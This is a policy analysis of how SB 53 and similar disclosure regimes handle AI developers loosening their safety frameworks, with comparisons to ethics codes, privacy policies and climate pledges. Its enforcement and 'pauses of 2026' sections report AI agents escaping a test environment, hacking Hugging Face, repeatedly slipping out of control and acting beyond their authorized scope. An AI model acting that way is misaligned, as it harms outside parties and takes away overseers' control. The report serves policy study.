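SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report problems and entitles whistleblowers who win in court to have their legal fees paid (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). These protections help when a company breaks a rule or hides a change, but if it has announced that it is weakening a rule, there is no violation to report.

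Employees can still object or resign, and this probably matters most to a company like Anthropic, which recruits people who care about safety. But employees may also accept the competitive argument for weakening. In August, a Google DeepMind employee who had joined 1,133 other AI insiders in asking Washington for a way to slow the race said that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off. The employee asked whether anyone thought xAI would ever slow down voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Someone who thinks that way may dislike a weakening without blaming their employer.

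In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It took in more money in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. Some customers may have minded, but any business it lost was small next to its growth.

Investors may even prefer the weaker text. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing deal with risks. One is that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which could harm its reputation and bring in regulators. This gives investors a reason to care about safety, but a firm promise to stop training is a business risk too. thezvi reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to do much of the work of improving AI. An investor who believed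 that would not want Anthropic to restore the promise.

**Legislators.** A weakening could persuade lawmakers to replace disclosure rules with minimum standards for frameworks, as the New York bill would do. This might deter a company that wants to avoid regulation, but the companies with the best-documented weakenings say they want more regulation. OpenAI, which opposed California's first attempt at such a law in 2024, asked the state in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training. A stricter law would also bind a company's competitors, and Anthropic says it needs that before it can promise more.

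In 2026, lawmakers mostly reacted to AI agents escaping from their developers' control. By early October, California's governor had signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order that called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A company deciding whether to edit its framework would have seen that hacking incidents lead to new laws much faster than such edits do.

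A developer that explains why it weakened its framework therefore suffers mostly damage to its reputation, and the damage is worst for companies that made a point of being careful. A company that never promised much has little to lose through any of these routes.

### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that runs the AI Policy Watchtower, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

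According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, and OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies.

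This dispute shows how a developer can change a framework without editing it. If the old wording required safeguards for every High model, OpenAI's reading weakened the framework by adding a second condition for triggering them. But the framework kept its version number, and the new condition appeared in a report about one model, so comparing framework versions would not have revealed the change.

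The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed. The same complaint would be harder to make now, because in May OpenAI named as its legal framework the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promises measures "as appropriate".

The other actions all followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the hack did not trigger any of SB 53's disclosure rules. One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured.

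| Date in 2026 | Action | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking its framework | OpenAI denies it; the state will not comment |
| 4 August | A group of state attorneys general writes to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack | Request for information |
| September | California's Attorney General opens a formal investigation of the hack | Lawsuit in November |
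| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission probe of the AI industry | No result announced |
| About 1 October | California subpoenas OpenAI | State calls the response inadequate |
| 12 November | Four advocacy groups sue five developers | Pending |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Pending |

Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticized OpenAI in the August letter for not confirming that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the group grew to fifteen states, including Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah. So Republican-led states are also willing to question developers, although most have no framework law to enforce.

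California's subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into security incidents at OpenAI. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's office also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. It has been building the expertise to do so since at least February, when it was setting up an AI oversight program, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

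In November, the state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, but neither claim was brought under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models and of failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were incidents OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

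California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far below SB 53's $1 million maximum, but if a court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, 400 customers would bring the penalty to that amount. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides neither remedy for a breach of a framework. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

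In the biggest AI safety case so far, California led with a general consumer protection law and nuisance law, even though it has a statute written for frontier developers. The older laws cover conduct inside a company and allow stronger remedies.

None of these actions is about a company loosening its framework or failing to explain a change. As far as the public record shows, xAI has faced no consequences for its missing justification. The EU could be different, since the Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines since August 2026, but the AI Office could question a developer about its changelog without the public finding out. So far, companies have seen no penalty for a badly explained weakening that might deter them from doing the same.

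### What developers did under the new rules

Anthropic and xAI both published new texts in the last two weeks of December 2025, just before California's duty began, which suggests that a legal deadline makes companies write things down. Developers also added more commitments in 2026 than before, though Meta accounts for much of the increase. SB 53 would have required a company to add text on any required topic it had neglected.

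Neither fact shows that any developer kept a promise it would otherwise have weakened. The best candidate is OpenAI, which changed its framework heavily in April 2025 and has not issued a new version since. The law may have made it more cautious. But the April 2025 framework, version 2, had already loosened most of the commitments it changed, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests the remaining wording was flexible enough for OpenAI to work with. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework anyway.

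The evidence against deterrence is more direct. Three of the most serious weakenings on record came after the duty began. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks later, Meta gave up "Do not release" in April, and xAI removed its limit on dishonesty in June. Anthropic could avoid the duty because it had already called the policy voluntary, but Meta and xAI don't appear to have had a second document to rely on. Zhu's before-and-after figures don't outweigh these cases, because they depend too much on which companies they include.

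If the duty only records weakening, developers should also be explaining their changes better, and there is little sign of that. Anthropic was publishing detailed reasons in 2024, when no law required it to, and xAI has apparently never published any. Meta may have improved, since it published an account of its 2026 revision but none of its unlabelled edit in 2025. But Meta would probably have said something about a full new version even without the duty.

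The compliance documents best fit the possibility that the duty leads developers to make vaguer promises. Anthropic's promise about security audits and OpenAI's promises about safeguards are less specific in the enforceable text than in the older one. However, the developers had strong reasons other than the law to prefer flexible wording, and they were loosening their frameworks before any law applied. Even so, developers will probably write more promises this way as enforcement becomes more credible.

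A published explanation could even make the next weakening easier. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use its reasons as an excuse to cut back without adding Anthropic's new reports and goals. Meta's change came six weeks after Anthropic's. There is no evidence that Anthropic's change led to Meta's, but a company that wants to drop a similar promise no longer has to be the first to call it unrealistic.

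### The pauses of 2026

All of this concerns the frameworks' wording, but in the same year two companies did some of what the strictest old promises had called for.

In August 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and said a significant amount of work on its Astra model would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Next Web reported that research and customer products continued. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal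 tests.

OpenAI's framework probably did require part of this. Version 2 requires safeguards while a model at the Critical level is still in development, and by August OpenAI thought that Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity. Stopping the work that fell short of a stricter security standard is close to what the framework requires, and OpenAI did so before it formally classed the model as Critical. The two-week halt is harder to attribute to the framework, because it also covered other models and came within a month of OpenAI's disclosure of the hack. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, which seems fair for the measures on Astra.

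Anthropic's case is clearer. It paused some training six months after dropping its general promise to pause, apparently because its models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests. By August, its policy promised delays only for models far more capable than those it was testing. Williams and Freund had noted that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet its remaining commitments.

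Critics of version 3.0 should take only some comfort from that. Anthropic paused for a few weeks to fix a known problem, whereas its old promise was to pause for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, even if that meant falling behind. Nobody has tested a pause that would make the company fall behind, and thezvi concludes from the stock market filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond letting in outside evaluators.

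The withheld model is the most ambiguous case. Under version 2, a model's failure to respect its limits does not by itself block its release, because OpenAI put most such misbehavior in its research categories. But OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of a powerful hacking model that acted outside its instructions. OpenAI was also under state investigation by then. A cautious company would have withheld the model in those circumstances whatever its framework required.

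If the state's complaint is accurate, OpenAI also did less than it had promised. The state alleges that in the weeks before the hack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, while assuring the public that it tested its models under constant oversight. OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face days later.

In these cases, companies responded more to incidents than to the wording of their frameworks. That makes any single weakening look less important, since companies will sometimes do more than they promised. But incidents prompt action only after something has gone wrong, while a threshold is meant to make a company stop earlier. For some of the dangers in these frameworks, such as a new biological weapon, the first incident could be catastrophic.

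### What a record is worth without deterrence

Even if explanations deter nobody, critics need them. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex only because it could compare the published framework with the published safety report. OpenAI released such documents before any law required it to, but it was free to stop. California law now requires large developers to publish them.

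Because both versions were online, Williams and Freund could show that Anthropic had moved strong security from its commitments to its list of recommendations. Studying the texts also softened their first reaction, so a full explanation can help a company with a reasonable case, an opportunity xAI has given up.

Public assurances are also the basis of California's claim that OpenAI misled people. A company that had said nothing about how it contained its models would have been harder to accuse of deception. This is a benefit of requiring companies to describe their practices, although it depends on a law much older than SB 53.

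But some of the most important facts of 2026, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, were not in any framework, so comparing versions could not have revealed them. The number of times OpenAI lost control came out in its dealings with the Attorney General, who complains that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. From January 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports, which could help readers judge whether looser promises lead to worse practice. The summaries will be anonymous, though, so readers may not be able to match an incident to the company whose framework changed.

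## What happened when other laws made companies disclose changes to their own rules

California's duty to explain changes is less than a year old, so there is little evidence of its effect. But similar duties have covered companies' ethics codes, boards and privacy policies, some for more than twenty years, so researchers have had time to measure what companies did.

### Ethics codes after Enron

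Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its board let senior executives take lucrative stakes in entities that Enron used to move assets and debts off its books. Congress responded with section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers. They must also disclose any change to the code and any waiver (permission for an executive to depart from it), either on their website or under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, a short filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Cooley gives the deadline for these filings as four business days, compared with the 30 days that California allows AI developers.

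Congress listed some standards that a code should promote but did not ban the conflicts of interest that had caused the scandal. As under SB 53, the company writes the rules and the law requires it to report changes to them.

In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller found that 200 randomly chosen companies had disclosed a total of one waiver in five years. Because other disclosure rules overlap with section 406, the researchers could check whether companies had left anything out. They found 33 cases in which a company appeared to have broken the law. In another 70, the company had stayed within the law because its code was too weak to forbid the kind of conflict seen at Enron. In the six years after the Act passed, all companies together filed 36 waivers with the SEC. Share prices generally didn't react to these, which suggests that companies disclosed only the harmless ones.

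*Placebo Statutes?* (2010), a reply by Georgetown law professor Langevoort, traced much of the failure to the word "departure." The SEC defined a waiver as approval of a "material departure" from the code. Many codes let an executive do business with the company if independent directors find the deal fair, and it was unclear whether that approval was a departure. An American Bar Association committee told the SEC it was not and asked for a rule saying so. The SEC left the point out of its final rule and never publicly challenged the committee's reading, which spread among securities lawyers. *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers* (2006), by Madoka Mori, described companies that relied on this reading to keep approvals from investors.

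OpenAI answered the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in a similar way. If it had only interpreted its framework, it had made no change that it needed to justify.

Langevoort agreed that section 406 was hardly worth the effort, but he blamed Congress more than the SEC or the lawyers. He also disputed that a sound code must ban every conflict of interest, since company law normally allows deals that are disclosed and fair. The count of 70 weak codes therefore depends partly on how strict a code ought to be. The count of 33 apparent violations also depends on how a waiver is defined, but one disclosure from 200 companies is very low under almost any definition.

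Companies report changes to their codes more often than waivers. Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues (2024), in *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, used software to sort all 2,121 Item 5.05 filings from 2004 to 2020 by topic. That is about 125 a year from thousands of public companies. The number fell over time, perhaps partly because companies moved their notices to their websites, and most of the later filings were "updates and clarifications". Trading volume and volatility changed significantly after a filing, though share prices did not, so at least some investors noticed.

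There is little direct evidence on whether the codes became vaguer. Researchers at the Mendoza School of Business compared the codes of 350 large American companies in 2008 and 2019 and found that they had grown by an average of 29%, with new passages on subjects such as bribery and cybersecurity. But a longer code can still be weaker, and nobody seems to have tracked individual promises from one version to the next, as Zhu did for safety frameworks.

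Some evidence supports the law. Venzuela (2016), in *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics*, reported that companies whose senior financial officers adopted an ethics code had to correct their published earnings less often. But this finding is about having a code, not disclosing changes to it, and companies that take ethics codes seriously may also keep better accounts.

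SB 53 has an important advantage over section 406, which let a company grant its finance chief any waiver as long as the company reported it. Under SB 53, an AI developer that makes an exception to its own framework may be breaking the law. But under both laws the company decides first whether a change is material, and the SEC's silence shows how quickly a reading that suits companies can become standard practice if the regulator doesn't object early.

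Rodrigues and Stegemoller recommended replacing the duty to report waivers with a duty to disclose promptly any deal between a company and its top executives, whatever the company's own code said. A similar rule for AI would require developers to publish the safeguards on each new model in a standard form. On safeguards, SB 53's model reports need only summarise the steps that the developer's own framework calls for, so a developer that weakens its framework also has less to report.

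### Departures from a shared code

In Britain, by contrast, a regulator writes the standard for listed companies. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers matters such as how long a chair may serve and who sits on the audit committee. Under a system called "comply or explain", a company may depart from any of the Code's detailed provisions, but the stock market's listing rules require it to disclose that it has, and under the Code it should also explain why.

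*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with an earlier version of the Code rose over the period, but companies that did not comply often gave standard explanations, and the study found problems with enforcement and monitoring. The rise can't be credited entirely to the rule, because investors were paying more attention to boards everywhere after Enron. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reported a speech in which the FRC's chairman said that 94% of companies met all of the provisions, or all but one or two, by 2014. He argued that the option to explain had let the FRC set higher standards than it could have imposed as hard rules, and announced that the FRC would examine the explanations more closely.

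The FRC now reviews the reports of 100 companies every year. FRC (2025) found that 25 had departed from at least one provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code, and that their explanations were increasingly clear and specific. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported 39 a year later. If the share of all companies departing from the Code had stayed the same, random samples of 100 would differ by 14 points or more only about 3% of the time. But companies were reporting against a new edition of the Code for the first time, and Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) notes that the FRC considers the result broadly in line with a long-term average of about a third.

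Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) adds that almost all of the 39 companies clearly identified the provision they had departed from, although the FRC thought their explanations could be better. In Zhu's study, AI developers fully identified only about a third of their material changes. The comparison is rough, since a company with one or two departures has far less to describe than a developer that has rewritten its whole framework. But numbered provisions clearly help, because when a British company reports that it departed from Provision 19, any shareholder can look up the rule and see that the chair has stayed more than nine years.

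A shared code also keeps old departures visible. A company whose chair has stayed too long must say so in every annual report until it appoints a new one. Under SB 53, a developer explains a weakening once, and its next change is then compared with the weaker text. Anthropic could publish later versions of its policy without having to mention the pause again.

Shareholders are also better placed than readers of safety frameworks to demand good explanations, because they can vote against a company's directors. Even so, many of the companies that Arcot and colleagues studied gave standard explanations, which is a reason to expect little from written justifications to readers who have no vote.

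### Privacy policies and changing the rules afterwards

American privacy policies developed much as safety frameworks did. In the 1990s, policymakers let websites describe their own data practices, mostly voluntarily, and left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to punish false descriptions. California required commercial websites to post privacy policies in 2004.

That year the FTC also brought its first case over a company's material change to its privacy policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme to parents, had said in its policy that it did not sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and that it would notify them of material changes. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), the company began renting out customers' names, addresses and purchase histories in April 2003,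 along with their children's age range and sex. On 20 June it posted a new policy saying that it might share such information with "reputable companies", but it didn't point out the change. It kept renting out data collected under the old policy until it suspended the rentals around 1 July, having earned $4,608 from them.

The FTC charged that the company's old promises became false once the rentals began, and that it deceived customers by not telling them about the change as it had promised. The third charge matters most here because it concerned the change itself. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair because it was likely to cause customers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. In an FTC press release, the head of its consumer protection bureau said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

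Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) barred it for at least twenty years from applying a material change in its privacy policy to information it already held, unless the customer actively agreed. The company could still loosen the policy for new data at any time.

The FTC kept to this position in 2023, when it acted against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company that had changed its privacy policy retroactively. WilmerHale (2023) called the unfairness claim perhaps the most notable part of the case. The agency gave AI companies a similar warning in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the post as objecting to any "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" that loosens data practices.

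The broader record is less encouraging, because privacy policies have become longer and harder to read. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected 1,071,488 Internet Archive copies of policies from more than 130,000 websites. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, and its reading level rose from US grade 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which covered policies from 1996 to 2021, also found that they had become less readable, particularly around the time of new privacy laws.

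Amos and colleagues noticed that the phrases "may include" and "may collect" had become more common, with the share of policies containing each phrase rising by more than 20 percentage points from its lowest point to its highest. They suggested that policies might be becoming more ambiguous but left the question to future research. The rise is weak evidence of growing ambiguity because longer documents are more likely to contain any given phrase. The researchers also did not trace whether companies had replaced firm promises with "may".

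Their evidence on omissions is stronger. Other researchers had found web beacons, tiny hidden images that track visitors, on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular websites, but only 25.8% of policies in 2019 mentioned them. The two figures cover different groups of websites, and some policies may leave the explanation to a linked policy from an advertiser, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Similar omissions in safety frameworks would be harder to detect, because researchers could find the trackers from outside, whereas outsiders usually can't see how a developer protects its models.

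The policies changed most when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. The law specifies what a company must tell people about its use of their data, and regulators can impose heavy penalties. In the first half of 2018, policies that used phrases associated with the GDPR were on average 136 lines longer than in the previous snapshot, while the others were 15 lines longer. Amos and colleagues also cite a comparison of policies from 2016 and 2019, which found that the later ones were generally more specific. So when a law listed what companies had to disclose, their policies became more detailed, but the texts alone don't show whether the companies handled data any better.

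### Holding a model to the framework it started under

A law could apply the principle in the Gateway case to safety frameworks by holding each model to the framework in force when its training began. A developer could then loosen its rules for future models but not for one it was about to release. Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the ASL-3 standard as it stood before Anthropic narrowed it. If OpenAI's rewrite raised its Critical threshold, Astra would still count as Critical. The rule would also determine which version binds a developer during California's 30-day window.

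The FTC probably couldn't impose this rule by analogy with Gateway. Gateway's customers had given the company their personal details in return for a promise, so the agency could require it to ask them before breaking that promise. The people a dangerous model might harm have made no such exchange, and nobody can consent on their behalf. A legislature would have to write the rule, with an exception for corrections. The rule would also have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause only for a short time, because the company could have started training its next model under the new policy.

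### A benchmark, an audience and a checker

Disclosure seems to work better when readers have a clear standard to compare the company with, when they can act if it falls short, and when somebody checks the disclosures.

| Rules | Standard for comparison | Who can act on a disclosure | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics codes, section 406 | The company's own code | Investors, who mostly saw nothing worth acting on | The SEC, with no high-profile case by 2010 | Very few waivers disclosed |
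| UK Corporate Governance Code | A shared code with numbered provisions | Shareholders, who vote on directors | The FRC, which samples 100 companies a year | Compliance rose, but explanations were often standard |
| US privacy policies | The company's own policy | Customers, who often don't read it | The FTC, case by case | Longer policies with large omissions, but a legal risk for retroactive changes |
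| EU privacy policies under the GDPR | A list of required disclosures | Users and regulators | Data protection authorities | The most widespread rewriting in a decade |
| Safety frameworks, SB 53 | The developer's previous version | Mainly employees, customers and legislators | The Attorney General | No clear effect yet |

These regimes differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. But the GDPR changed what companies wrote even though ordinary users often don't read privacy policies, so a strong regulator with a specific list may be able to make up for an inattentive audience. Section 406 suggests that it is harder for an attentive audience to make up for weak regulation, because investors had money at stake but couldn't react to waivers that companies never disclosed.

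The EU's AI Office and Illinois's future auditors could do the checking for safety frameworks, but neither has a standard as clear as Britain's numbered provisions. That standard could be a short list of promises that several leading developers have already made, with each developer stating every year which ones it doesn't meet and why. If the list included a commitment to hold back a model without adequate safeguards, Anthropic would have to explain every year why it no longer makes that promise unconditionally. The 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used could also be a starting point, but they would be less useful. Most frameworks scored so low against them that developers would have to explain nearly everything, and would probably soon copy the same paragraphs each year.

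## The Paris Agreement's rule against weaker pledges, and whether it fits safety frameworks

Laws on ethics codes and privacy policies mostly let a company loosen its own rules as long as it tells people. Under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that countries adopted in 2015, each country also writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), but each new pledge should go further than the last. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for safety frameworks, so it matters how countries have behaved under the Paris rule.

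### What countries owe when they change a pledge

Under Article 4.3 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each country's next pledge "will represent a progression" beyond its current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition", in light of its circumstances. Article 3 has a similar line about countries' efforts as a whole. Article 4.11 allows a country to adjust its existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

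The procedural duties are firmer than Article 4.3 because they use "shall" rather than "will". Countries must submit a pledge every five years, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and provide the information others need to understand it. Rules adopted in 2018 also require each country to explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious, and how it has addressed progression beyond its previous pledge. A government must therefore give reasons with every pledge, whereas a developer in California must give them only when it materially modifies its framework.

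The country decides what those reasons are, and nobody with official authority can reject them. Lavanya Rajamani examines the treaty's review bodies in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*. Expert reviewers check a country's reports for clarity and consistency, but the rules forbid them to judge whether its pledge is adequate. A "global stocktake" every five years assesses only collective progress. The compliance committee is "non-punitive" and can't consider what a pledge contains, so it can't act against a government for a weak pledge submitted on time. By April 2025 the committee had opened proceedings involving 171 parties over the duty to submit a pledge.

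### Is a weaker pledge unlawful?

Lawyers have argued about whether a country may lower its pledge since at least 2017, when the United States was deciding whether to stay in the Agreement. C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a brief from an American climate policy group, argued that it may. Susan Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer, and the law professor Daniel Bodansky contributed to the brief. It argued that Article 4.11 encourages countries to strengthen their pledges but does not prohibit them from weakening them. It interpreted Article 4.2, which requires countries to "maintain" successive pledges, as a duty always to have a pledge in place, not to keep any particular one.

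The brief's best evidence is the negotiating history. Some negotiators wanted to ban downward revisions, but the others rejected the idea for two reasons. Countries might make weaker initial pledges if they could never reduce them, and a country that could adjust its pledge might be less likely to leave. The option to adjust its pledge did not keep the United States in the agreement, as its president announced a month after the brief that the country would withdraw.

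Others think the duty to strengthen pledges is binding. *2020 Climate Targets* (2020), a commentary in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, said countries were "legally obliged" to raise their ambition that year.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice largely agreed with this second group in an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly. The judges rejected some governments' argument that Article 4.3 only expresses a hope. They read "will" as prescriptive and concluded that a country's pledges "must become more demanding over time". They also said that countries have limited discretion over what they pledge, must meet a "stringent" standard of care, and must aim for pledges that together can limit warming to 1.5°C. But they did not say precisely what counts as a progression. The opinion does not bind countries, though CAUL OER Collective's open textbook *The ICJ’s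 Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* describes it as an authoritative statement of the law, partly because the judges were unanimous.

Rajamani, who had written about the legality of downgrading with Jutta Brunnée in 2017, found the court's reading of "will" hard to defend. Eleven of the nineteen provisions in Article 4 use "shall" for an obligation. Where "will" appears elsewhere in the article, it expresses a prediction, for example that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. She reads Article 4.3 as a prediction that carries a strong expectation but not a legal duty. She criticised the result even though she had acted for Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, in the case.

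The two sides partly address different questions. The C2ES brief concerns a country that lowers its current pledge, while the court was discussing the next pledge and did not mention Article 4.11 in that part of its opinion. If both are right, a country could lower its current pledge and then submit a new one that goes slightly further than the lowered version, because Article 4.3 compares a new pledge with the "then current" one. A court might call that bad faith, but the text doesn't clearly rule it out. California's SB 53 has the same loophole because it covers only the latest change.

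So far the opinion has affected courts more than negotiators. The decisions of the 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, did not mention it, and only small island states have cited it in their recent pledges. But in January 2026 a Dutch court cited it in ruling that the Netherlands was not making a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. The case concerned the country's overall policy, not a weakened pledge, but it shows how useful a fixed external goal can be to a judge.

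### Brazil's higher baseline

Brazil weakened its pledge in December 2020 without changing its headline number. In 2015 it had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 37% below 2005 levels by 2025, and had indicated a cut of 43% by 2030. It also gave the resulting emissions in tonnes, which Climate Action Tracker (2020), an independent project that rates governments' pledges, lists as 1.3 billion in 2025 and 1.2 billion in 2030.

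The update kept both percentages but used a new estimate of Brazil's emissions in 2005. Observatório do Clima (2020), a Brazilian climate group, worked out what this did to the 2030 target:

- 2015 pledge: 2.1 billion tonnes × (1 − 0.43) = 1.2 billion tonnes
- 2020 pledge: 2.8 billion tonnes × (1 − 0.43) = 1.6 billion tonnes

Brazil's new target allowed it to emit about 400 million more tonnes in 2030. Keeping the limit at 1.2 billion tonnes with the new baseline would have required a pledge to cut emissions by 57%. Brazil emitted 1.57 billion tonnes in 2019, according to Rainforest Foundation Norway's *Brazil increases emission allowance in new climate plan*, so it could have met the new 2030 target without reducing its emissions.

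Brazil had a legitimate reason to change the baseline. Its scientists had improved their estimates of emissions from land use, and a government should use the best figures it has. But Brazil kept the same percentage and, as Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* points out, omitted the tonnes it had stated in 2015, so someone who read only the new pledge would have seen an unchanged target of 43%.

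The Rio Times reported that an international assessment put the increase at about 300 million tonnes. Climate Action Tracker calculated more than 400 million and said Brazil had broken the requirement to go further.

Brazil's revision strengthened its pledge in some ways, turning the 2030 target from "indicative" into a commitment and adding an aim of climate neutrality by 2060, though this depended partly on foreign money. It also dropped the targets for stopping illegal deforestation and restoring forests. Many revisions of safety frameworks similarly strengthen some terms and weaken others, but with Brazil anyone could convert the most important change into tonnes of emissions and see whether the total had risen or fallen.

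In 2022, Brazil raised its 2030 cut to 50%. The Brazilian Report called the new pledge "a dud" because the government kept shifting the baseline. A 50% cut reaches the original 1.2 billion tonnes only if the baseline is 2.4 billion or lower. *Brazil submits to the UN its new NDC* (Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) gives the next pledge, for 2035, as a cut of 59% to 67%, which it says means emissions of 850 million to 1.05 billion tonnes. Those figures imply a 2005 baseline of about 2.6 billion tonnes, so the baseline had moved again. The change mattered less because Brazil had also stated the target in tonnes, which made the pledge easier to check.

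### Mexico's pledge in court

Mexico did something similar in December 2020. It had promised to keep its 2030 emissions 22% below "business as usual", a forecast of emissions without new policies. It kept the 22% but raised the forecast, and it dropped its target for emissions to peak in 2026.

Greenpeace sued in March 2021, arguing that the 2020 pledge violated a principle of human rights law against going backwards. Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Instituto Nacional de Ecología y Cambio Climático and Others* records the rulings that followed. A judge ruled against Greenpeace in July. In September an appeal court, unaware of that decision, suspended the 2020 pledge as regressive and reinstated the 2015 one. In December 2022 the same appeal court dismissed the case because Greenpeace had not proved that the 2020 pledge was weaker, or that it would allow up to 14 million more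 tonnes of emissions.

The Paris Agreement's rule against weaker pledges gave a court grounds to suspend a national climate pledge for about 15 months. No one has obtained a similar suspension of a safety framework. The climate challenge eventually failed over evidence, even though both pledges contained numbers.

The gap between the two pledges depends on which emissions are counted. Climate Action Tracker's *Mexico*, which leaves out forests and land use, puts the 2015 pledge at 757 million tonnes in 2030 and the 2020 pledge at 882 to 954 million. The difference is at least 125 million tonnes, about nine times what Greenpeace alleged, though part of it may come from newer conversion factors that the tracker applied to the 2020 pledge. The tracker still describes the 2020 pledge as invalid because of the September 2021 ruling, although the court later dismissed the case.

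Mexico had already replaced the pledge by then. In November 2022 it promised a cut of 30% with its own resources, plus 5% with foreign support. Climate Action Tracker estimates that the 30% cut would leave emissions of 803 to 874 million tonnes, more than under the original pledge, even though the percentage rose from 22%.

### The latest round

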